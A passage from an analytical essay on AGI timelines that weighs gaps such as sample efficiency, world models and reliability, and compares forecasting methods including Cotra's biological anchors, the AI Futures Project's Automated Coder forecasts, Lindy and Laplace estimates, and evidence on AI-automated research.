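### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a hundred thousand times as much. The gap is similar in driving. A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours before she could take her driving test in Florida, while Waymo's driverless software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, she would have driven 1,500 miles, so Waymo's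 real-road distance is over 130,000 times hers.

These ratios exaggerate the gap. A learner driver has already spent years watching how objects move, and evolution shaped the brain before that. Waymo also aims to be safer than a new driver. A trained LLM can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, which is very efficient if one ignores its training.

Developers currently make up for low efficiency with more data, but the supply is limited. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will have used up the stock of good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers already use other models to generate synthetic data, and they reuse good text several times. Since 2023, researchers have held a contest, BabyLM, to train the best model on at most 100 million words. The best entry in the first year beat some models trained on trillions of words, but mainly on tests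 of grammar and basic language understanding.

Of the four gaps, sample efficiency is the most likely to need a breakthrough, because nobody can specify a general solution. This is partly because nobody knows how people learn from so little data. A researcher can say precisely what success would look like, such as a model that learns to drive in 50 hours, without knowing how to build it.

### World models

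A world model predicts what will happen next if somebody takes a certain action. If *s* is the present state of the world and *a* is an action, then

next state = *f*(*s*, *a*)

A system that has learned *f* can plan by trying out sequences of actions in its model and choosing one that leads to the goal state. LeCun considers such models essential because they let a system plan in situations it has never encountered. He makes this case in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, where he says the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" as well as larger-scale engineering.

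His first argument is that video contains too much detail to predict the way an LLM predicts text. An LLM can give a probability to every possible next word because there are only tens of thousands of them. But even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 shades, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of the detail is also impossible to predict, like the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun compares the solution to the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature and volume without using the position of each molecule.

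LeCun's proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture or JEPA, learns what to ignore. One network, the encoder *E*, turns each observation into a short list of numbers. Another, the predictor *P*, tries to predict the list for a later observation *y* from the list for the present one *x*. Training reduces the error

|*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)|²

If the encoder produces the same list for every input, the error is zero but the system has learned nothing. LeCun and Manyika describe preventing this collapse as the main difficulty. Researchers have several ways to do it, and Meta has built working versions. According to Transformer, a robot using one of them, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before on command. But world models of this kind have so far handled only fairly short, specific tasks.

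Text may already teach more about the world than LeCun allows. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. But a network's internal model of the world can be badly flawed. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes in New York, and it gave valid directions almost every time. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. The street map they reconstructed from its answers contained roads that do not exist.

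LeCun also says that a pure LLM does not search for the best answer. He accepts that systems that generate many answers and select among them do search, but he calls their method primitive because it works with words rather than abstract representations. The leading models are no longer pure LLMs in his sense, so the disagreement is now largely about whether this kind of search can be made good enough.

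Of the four gaps, the lack of world models has the most detailed proposed solution, but there are competing proposals. Google DeepMind has built systems that generate images of a simulated world, an approach LeCun thinks will fail.

### Reliability

A model that does a task correctly nine times out of ten may still be of little use if nobody knows which answer is wrong. In 2023 Sutskever, then at OpenAI, said he did not expect LLMs to disappoint economically, but that if they did, the most likely reason would be poor reliability. He compared them to his own car, which seemed able to drive itself in every situation but was still far from reliable.

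METR's formula for time horizons gives an idea of the size of the gap. In METR's first published figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 59 minutes, and an 80% chance on tasks of 15 minutes. This corresponds to a value of about 1 for β, the number that says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula then becomes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

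A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours completes two-and-a-half-hour tasks 80% of the time, tasks of about six minutes 99% of the time, and 36-second tasks 99.9% of the time. METR has too few tasks to measure the last two success rates directly, so those figures are only illustrations.

By the same calculation, the need for reliability can look like a delay rather than a barrier. If every horizon doubles every four months and β stays the same, the 99% horizon would grow from six minutes to ten hours in 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years. Developers also add checks. If a model fails 5% of the time and a second program catches nine out of ten failures, only 0.5% of attempts end in an uncaught failure. This works best where checking a result is easier than producing it, as with computer code that can be run against tests.

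Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI study, told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass through a fixed number of layers. Such circuits represent some simple concepts awkwardly, which is a reason to think that some errors will persist under these approaches. In Go, for instance, a group is any number of connected stones. An ordinary program can find a group by moving from each stone to its neighbours until none are left. A fixed circuit has to approximate the rule, and the approximation may fail in some cases.

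Players have found such holes. In 2023 an amateur beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in 14 of 15 games by surrounding its stones in a large circle that it failed to recognise as a threat. In 2024 researchers tested three ways to make programs of this kind more robust, but new opponents they trained beat all three. Having an LLM write out its reasoning partly answers Russell's objection, because the LLM runs the circuit again for every word and can therefore take as many steps as a problem needs. It can also write the ordinary program and run it.

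Specialists can describe many practical ways to make AI more reliable, but none that would guarantee reliability on unfamiliar problems. Forecasters who think AGI can do without that guarantee would count more of the remaining work as ordinary engineering than those who think it is essential.

### A named gap and a known next step

Experts can name what is missing without knowing how to build it, so more than engineering may remain. IPv6 was a fully known next step because engineers had written down the solution in 1995. For sample efficiency, researchers have identified the problem but have no solution. Continual learning and world models lie in between, with candidate solutions that have worked on a small scale.

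It is still much better to know what is missing than not to know, because researchers who can state a problem can build tests for it, compare proposals and recognise a solution. But stating a problem does not let them predict how long it will take to solve, as the long wait for backpropagation showed.

The list may also be wrong. The examples Ernest Davis gave in 2019 of things computers could not do suggest that a gap can close without the new approach critics thought it would require. Other gaps may not matter for a given goal, as Amodei says of continual learning. The list may also omit something essential because current systems fail too early to reveal it. Similarly, the designers of the first ARPANET protocol did not discover the need to handle unreliable networks until they had to connect one.

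One missing idea could account for several gaps. A good world model might let a system learn from less experience, and more efficient learning might make continual learning easier. Suppose each of the four gaps has a 70% chance of closing within ten years. The chance that all four close is about 24% (0.7⁴) if they are independent, but 70% if one underlying weakness causes them all. Sutskever's emphasis on generalisation suggests something like a single cause, while The Decoder's summary of the AAAI study seems to describe separate shortcomings.

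### How far to trust the testimony

Most of the people in the table would gain if others believed them. Companies that sell LLMs need investors to pay for larger data centres. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending most are often those with the boldest forecasts, so their spending is not independent evidence for those forecasts. Russell told Live Science that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. But their critics have interests too. LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet all run start-ups whose value depends on scaling being insufficient, and academics who cannot afford the largest computers may prefer to believe that ideas matter more.

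Financial interest does not fully explain what LeCun and Amodei believe. LeCun published his proposal in 2022, while he worked for Meta, and he kept criticising LLMs as Meta spent heavily on them. Amodei wrote down his hypothesis before Anthropic existed. Both held their opinions before their companies existed, so their financial stakes are better evidence of how strongly they hold those opinions than of why they hold them.

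Amodei and LeCun may also disagree less than they appear to, because they are talking about different goals. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system that surpasses Nobel laureates in most relevant fields and works through a computer, without needing a body. LeCun measures AI against animals, especially their grasp of the physical world and their ability to plan. He dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. A system could therefore prove important theorems and design drugs, as Amodei predicts, while understanding the physical world less well than a cat does. Both men could then claim to have been right, so a forecaster would learn little by averaging their opinions.

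Experts on both sides have made claims that proved wrong, some confident and some tentative. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running study based at Stanford, suggests that the recent dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". ChatGPT came out the following year. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but within about a year language models were answering questions about this correctly. He also told Manyika that he had not expected simple prediction to work so well for text.

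Optimists have tended to be wrong about dates. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that September this was not true of the software industry as a whole, though Anthropic later claimed something close to it for its own programmers. Sarma and colleagues report that Anthropic also told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has almost begun, so it will soon be possible to check the forecast.

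## What each picture implies for the date

Predicting a date takes more than a belief about what AI still lacks. Someone who expects incremental progress must also estimate how fast AI will improve and what level it must reach, while someone who expects breakthroughs must estimate how many ideas are missing and how often such ideas come. Two people who agree about the technology can still give dates decades apart if their estimates differ.

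### Cotra's biological anchors

To predict a date by extending a trend, forecasters must assume that the trend will hold and that they know what level it must reach. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made both assumptions explicit in a report known as *Biological Anchors*. She measured progress in effective compute. Nobody knew how much of it transformative AI would need, so she based several guesses on biology. Some started from the computation a human brain performs, and one from the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. She weighted the guesses, estimated how fast effective compute would grow, and calculated when it would pass each one. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

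Most forecasters now think that is too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander, traces the error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data with the inputs to Cotra's model and to a 2023 extension by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. In the two models, effective compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Their inputs for spending and chip prices were close, but their figure for algorithmic progress was about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's was 200%.

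The size of the gap and the growth rate give the waiting time:

years = log(gap) / log(growth per year)

Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. From 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in 22 years, in about 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 12, in about 2032. Both models have more parts than this formula but respond similarly. With Epoch AI's numbers, the median in Davidson's model moves from 2043 to 2030.

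Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, but assumed a slower rate than the study found because she doubted that researchers could work directly on a transformative task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image program had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

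The growth rate affected the date more than the strange-looking anchors did. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a requirement a hundred times higher than expected delays the date by less than two years. But the rate is still uncertain, with estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year to more than tenfold. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the crossing would come in about 2036 with 1.5-fold efficiency growth and in 2027 with tenfold growth. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for using single values for such inputs, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

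Alexander judges the 2050s forecast wrong by comparing it with current opinion, which is a weaker test than waiting to see when AGI arrives. The corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion but has passed no other test.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at the time that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to produce advanced AI, people would probably find a better method first. He therefore expected advanced AI before Cotra's date, whether it came from deep learning or a replacement. No replacement has appeared, but forecasts have moved earlier because deep learning advanced faster than Cotra expected.

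A fast trend is of little use for predicting a date if the forecaster has misjudged how capable AI must become. In Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, the software engineer Steve Newman argues that AI is advancing quickly but still has a long way to go. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to win everything else. Then somebody notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with teammates, and that it can only carry out plans made in advance. When Newman wrote this in late 2024, he thought AI could not yet even attempt large parts of human work, such as managing a class of eight-year-olds. Effective compute can measure how far AI still has to go only if adding more of it eventually supplies the missing abilities, as Cotra assumed.

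### The AI Futures forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, avoids part of this problem by forecasting a nearer goal, the "Automated Coder". This is an AI that a leading AI company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this goal from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

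Kokotajlo now thought that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an Automated Coder needed an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person one year instead of three. For example, a model with an 80% horizon of one hour needs about 12.6 doublings to reach three working years of 2,000 hours each, which takes 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling. On its own, lowering the requirement to one year cuts that by 9 months, and doubling every 4 months cuts it by 19.

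Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and the forecasters came to see this as a serious weakness. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so a value of 1 means no help at all. In its simplest version, the method assumes that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

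*u*(*t*) − 1 = (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *u*₀ is today's uplift and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028.

The final level of uplift matters little here too, since setting it at 32 adds only about four months. Today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence on it conflicts. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the present uplift is 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months also gives early 2030.

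All three measures pointed to similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, and they admit that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them. All three also assume that AI progress will continue without a stall, so they would all fail if progress needed an idea that nobody has had yet.

Lifland has some evidence for adding a margin. The project's previous model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, while he said 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows them down. And an Automated Coder need not be AGI, which the forecasters say must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually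 all cognitive tasks.

### A waiting-time model for missing ideas

On the breakthrough path there is no trend to extend, but a forecaster can still calculate a wait from an assumed rate. Suppose that the ideas AGI needs arrive independently at an average of one every four years. The rate is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true one. If AGI needs *k* ideas and they arrive at a rate λ, the chance of having them all within *t* years is

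P = 1 − e^(−λ*t*) × [1 + λ*t* + (λ*t*)²/2! + … + (λ*t*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than *k* ideas have arrived.

| Ideas needed | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71% | 99% | 2.8 years |
| Two | 36% | 96% | 6.7 years |
| Three | 13% | 88% | 10.7 years |
| Five | 1% | 56% | 18.7 years |

Needing a breakthrough therefore doesn't mean AGI is distant. At this rate, someone who is sure that exactly one idea is missing should expect AGI sooner than many people expect incremental engineering to produce it, while someone who is sure that five are missing can almost rule it out for the next five years.

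Few people are sure how many ideas are missing, and this uncertainty makes both early and late dates more likely. A forecaster who is certain that three ideas are missing and one who thinks that one, three and five are equally likely both expect three on average. Their median waits are almost the same, at 10.7 and 10.1 years. But the uncertain forecaster gives a 28% chance that advanced AI will arrive within five years, against 13% for the certain one, and a 19% chance that it will take more than twenty, against 12%.

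The model is crude. It keeps the rate constant, although the number of researchers and the compute available to them have grown enormously. It assumes that ideas arrive independently, but one idea may make the next much easier, and a single idea may close several gaps at once. It also counts an idea as arriving when it works, which may be decades after somebody published it. The constant rate probably makes the waits too long. A faster rate shortens all of them in proportion, so at one idea every two years the median wait for three would be 5.3 years.

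### Alexander's estimate from the age of the transformer

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to people who say that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He uses the time since the last comparable idea, which avoids having to choose a rate. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again.

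The rule follows from assuming that there is nothing special about today. Let *t*₀ be the time since the last big idea, and let *f* be the fraction of the whole gap between that idea and the next that has already passed. If today is a random moment in the gap, *f* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The whole gap is *t*₀/*f*, so the remaining wait is *t*₀/*f* − *t*₀. That wait is no longer than *t* if *f* is at least *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which gives

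P(wait ≤ *t*) = *t*/(*t*₀ + *t*)

The transformer is nine years old, so the probability is 50% when *t* is nine and 3/12, or 25%, when *t* is three. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as the transformer should see a 25% chance of getting it within three years. For an idea as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the probability reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after sixteen.

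The result depends heavily on the starting event. These are the dates in Alexander's own list of landmarks, with the formula applied to each:

| Latest comparable idea | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Human feedback and chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
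| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

Choosing a row means deciding how big the missing idea is, which is the point in dispute. A critic could also apply the formula to a different kind of event, such as a general solution to catastrophic forgetting. Counting from 1988, the formula gives a median wait of 38 years for that solution and a 25% chance of one within about 13 years.

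Alexander's list also contains only ideas that led to today's LLMs. His 25% is the chance that some equally large idea arrives, and that idea might not help with the weakness that holds AGI back. If only half of such ideas would help, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and helps is about 12%.

One objection he expects is that the easy ideas have gone. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace. He therefore regards the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait. That is too strong for the upper end of the distribution, because the formula has a very long tail. It gives a 10% chance that nothing comparable to the transformer arrives for 81 years, whereas a constant rate with the same nine-year median gives a 10% chance of waiting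 more than about 30 years.

The other objection is that a new idea takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that time to scaling up, and the data centres now exist, so a laboratory could give a promising method enormous amounts of compute almost at once if the method runs well on chips chosen for transformers. A two-year delay would move the 25% point from three years to five and the median from nine to eleven. Another five-year delay would move them to eight and fourteen.

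Alexander also doubts that a stall would last. If scaling stopped working, he expects that laboratories would spend a few confused months trying the ideas they already have, and that progress would then resume at about the old rate. This fits the evidence that new kinds of machine usually start out only slightly better than old ones. But it assumes that one of those ideas is ready to work, and backpropagation, though already known in the 1990s, was not ready then.

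### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A longer-running record is the failure to build AGI at all. Lindy's formula is closely related to a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the Sun would rise the next day. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule gives the next trial a chance of success of

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

It follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely at the start, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains. After *n* trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + 1 + *m*). This is Alexander's formula with *n* + 1 in place of *t*₀.

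Epoch AI applies Laplace's rule to AGI by counting each year since 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field, as a trial. By 2021 there had been 65 failures, so the rule gives a 1.5% chance of AGI in the next year and a 54% chance by 2100. But it also implies that in 1956 there was an even chance of AGI within a year, which makes the later figures hard to trust.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on semi-informative priors*, replaced that even chance with a judgement about how often such ambitious projects succeed. He defined AGI as programs that perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* lists four inputs: the chance of success in the first trial, a number of "virtual successes" that governs how much each failure lowers the estimate, the starting date, and the definition of a trial.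 With one virtual success and a first-trial chance of *p*, the formula becomes

P(AGI within *m* years) = *m* / (1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

The chance of AGI by 2100 is 33% if *p* is 1 in 100, 18% if it is 1 in 300, and 7% if it is 1 in 1,000. Davidson's range for 2100 was 5% to 35%, with a central estimate of 20%. The probability rises if rapid growth in compute or in the number of researchers counts as extra trials.

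Davidson's method usually gives later dates than models built from technical trends, according to Sarma and colleagues, who value it mainly as a check on those models. Trend models may all share one mistake, and this method draws on the history of technology instead. But it ignores nearly everything anyone has learned about AI. With *p* at 1 in 300, the chance for the coming year was 1 in 365 after 65 failures and 1 in 370 after 70. The formula treats the years that produced ChatGPT and GPT-6 Astra as five more failures. The method gives a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the state of the field, but a forecaster in 2026 knows a good deal about it.

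### Multiplying ten required steps

Some of the lowest probabilities come from listing everything that must go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered a contest in which Open Philanthropy asked for arguments about the date of AGI. They took the goal to be AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all valuable tasks, at human cost or less, and that companies have deployed at scale. They estimated the chance of each of ten requirements, assuming that the earlier ones had come true, and multiplied:

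0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The first two numbers are the chances of finding the algorithms and of making AGI learn faster than people do. The 16% is the chance of running it for less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person. The next two are the chances of having cheap robots and of having enough chips and electric power. The last five are the chances of avoiding delay from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression.

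Missing ideas account for a fairly small part of this pessimism. If the first two requirements were certain to be met, the probability would rise only from 0.4% to 1.7%. Running costs are the hardest step, and their estimate assumes that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. In a 2020 review for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain.

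The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, so they checked for two mistakes. They say they left out no alternative routes, because their steps don't assume particular algorithms, requirements or timelines. Their one firm claim about technology is that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistor chips made in very expensive factories. They also say they accounted for success at earlier steps. For example, they raised their estimate for chip production because AGI would attract investment.

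Critics replied that the steps are not really separate requirements. Better algorithms reduce running costs, which reduces the number of chips needed, and a very capable AI can manage with clumsier robots. A war over Taiwan would make AGI harder to build by 2043 but not necessarily impossible. Suppose five independent factors are each equally likely to help or hinder, and AGI arrives in time if their total effect is better than average. The chance of that is one half, but someone who required all five to be favourable would multiply five one-half chances together and get about 3%.

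If success at the earlier steps raised the probabilities for robots and chips to 90% each, their estimate would rise from 0.4% to 1.2%. Raising the probability for the running-cost step to 80% as well would bring it to 6%. Treating the five possible disruptions as harmless would then give 16%, inside the judges' range. That last assumption goes too far, since a severe war could well delay AGI beyond 2043, but the calculation shows how much the estimate falls when every obstacle is treated as a complete barrier. Each added step makes a detailed scenario like *AI 2027* less likely, but the same isn't true of a goal that people can reach in several ways.

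### One forecast from both pictures

A forecaster who is unsure which path AI is on can calculate a date for each and weight them. In the following example, every input is invented. There is a 50% chance that AI is on the incremental path. In that case AGI arrives within five years with a probability of 60%, and within ten with a probability of 85%. On the breakthrough path, one, three and five missing ideas are equally likely, they arrive at one every four years, and developers need two more years to scale up the result. The waiting-time formula then gives 19% within five years and 41% within ten. The overall chance within five years is

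0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 19% ≈ 39%

and within ten years it is 63%. Changing one input at a time gives these ranges:

| Input | Values tried | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the incremental path | 25% or 75% | 29% or 50% | 52% or 74% |
| Chance of AGI in 5 and 10 years on that path | 30% and 60%, or 85% and 95% | 24% or 52% | 51% or 68% |
| Ideas missing on the breakthrough path | Five or one | 30% or 56% | 45% or 86% |
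| Rate of ideas | One every 8 years or every 2 | 35% or 46% | 54% or 78% |
| Time to scale up | 5 years or none | 30% or 44% | 57% or 67% |

Over five years, the speed of the trend matters slightly more than any other input. Over ten, the number of missing ideas matters most, and its range is almost twice as wide as any other. The chance of the incremental path is part of the same input, since it is the chance that no ideas are missing. Together, the two rows suggest that a forecaster would gain more from knowing how many ideas are missing than from a better estimate of how fast ideas come. Researchers also have less evidence about the number of missing ideas than about any other input.

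These rankings depend on the values tried. For someone already certain that exactly one idea is missing, the rate and the scale-up time matter more.

### Newman's indicators

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, Steve Newman lists observations that would help tell a slow path to AGI from a fast one. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. In his slow scenario, reasoning models keep improving on tidy problems with clear answers but struggle elsewhere. Further progress depends on breakthroughs as large as the transformer, which come every few years, and the world has not changed drastically by 2035. In his fast scenario, developers generate the training data they need, AI speeds up their experiments, and several breakthroughs arrive in quick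 succession.

Even then he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. He counted one major breakthrough, reasoning training, in the period of about two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. He thought AGI needed at least several more, so it should take at least twice as long. To expect AGI within three or four years, he wanted to see one breakthrough a year. By the waiting-time formula, the chance of three or more breakthroughs in four years is 32% if they come every two years on average, and 8% if they come every four.

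Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. His public indicators include:

- whether reasoning models improve on work without clear right answers
- whether AI can plan a marketing campaign from a company's own scattered files
- whether agents keep to a sensible plan for hours and resist trickery
- whether people who are not enthusiasts adopt them
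- whether a larger model brings broad gains
- whether spending on data centres keeps multiplying
- whether unexpected breakthroughs arrive, especially in continual learning

Several of these signs favour the fast scenario. GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems is the kind of result he asked for in mathematics. The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, nine months after its release. But the field does not seem to have met his condition of one breakthrough a year. Alexander's 2026 list of landmarks has nothing after 2024, and continual learning is still an open problem. Laboratories may, however, have kept a newer method secret.

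The incremental picture predicts rapid gains without new breakthroughs, so such gains should raise its weight. The size of the increase depends on how likely the same gains would be if necessary ideas were still missing. If an observation is *r* times as likely on the incremental path as on the breakthrough path, a forecaster should multiply the odds of the incremental path by *r*. If *r* is 2, even odds become two to one, or 67%, and the five-year chance in the weighted example rises from 39% to 46%. Steady improvement at messy work that lasts for weeks would justify a larger *r* than high scores in mathematics, because Newman's slow scenario also includes high scores.

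Other observations should change different inputs to the forecast. If performance stalled for two years while compute kept growing, the breakthrough path should get much more weight. If a new method solved continual learning, the estimated number of missing ideas should fall. If three such methods arrived in three years, the assumed rate of discovery should rise.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

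Published forecasts for "AGI" cover more than twenty years, partly because they are about different things. Lee (2026) contrasts three of them in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean-language article on whether anyone will be able to score such forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a much more demanding standard, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

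Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has questions about two levels of AI. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a short conversation test, do well on Winograd schemas and school mathematics, and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must also pass a two-hour test with expert questioners, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on programming and academic questions.

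| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than top experts at most non-physical work | 2047 |
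| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

All the dates are medians except the *State of AI Report*'s. In August the AI Futures Project said its timelines had shortened slightly. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its experts thought that was about 80% likely, so they gave AGI by 2050 only about a 40% chance.

In the waiting-time model, if one idea arrives every four years, a median of October 2032 corresponds to about two missing ideas and a median of 2050 to about six. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way. Some of the institute's experts may think that nothing is missing but that reaching the required cost will take decades.

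At the early extreme, some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

Recent results give some reason to make the latest predicted dates earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events the company heads expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. If that ratio held for longer forecasts, an event they expected in two years would take two to six. But Todd's evidence covers only eighteen months, and a panel that underestimated progress over that period can still be right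 about when AI will reach a goal that also requires it to be cheap and to outperform experts at most non-physical work.

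## Whether AI systems can find the missing ideas

The waiting-time model assumes missing ideas arrive at a constant rate. AI systems that do research could change that rate. If they could search for ideas themselves, a developer could speed up the search by buying more compute, and breakthroughs would depend on spending much as scaling does.

Such a system would propose ideas, write and run code to test them, and start the next round from the best ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already works this way on problems where a program can score every attempt. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dates from 1969.

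Suppose one proposal in 10,000 would work. A system that tests 1,000 proposals then has about a 10% chance of finding a success, and one that tests 30,000 has a 95% chance. But if the system never proposes the right kind of idea, more tests won't help. At $10 a test, 30,000 tests cost $300,000, but if each test needs a $1 million training run, the total is $30 billion. The measure of success also has to be reliable. A test that wrongly passes 1% of bad ideas would produce about 300 false successes along with three real ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

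### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

Most of the evidence from inside AI companies is about writing code and running experiments, and much less is about having ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

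The agents still need a good deal of help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents therefore completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text they produced. That share may understate their role in planning, because a good plan may take one sentence and the code to test it thousands of lines. But OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

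OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's supply of compute had also grown considerably, so the agents don't account for the whole increase.

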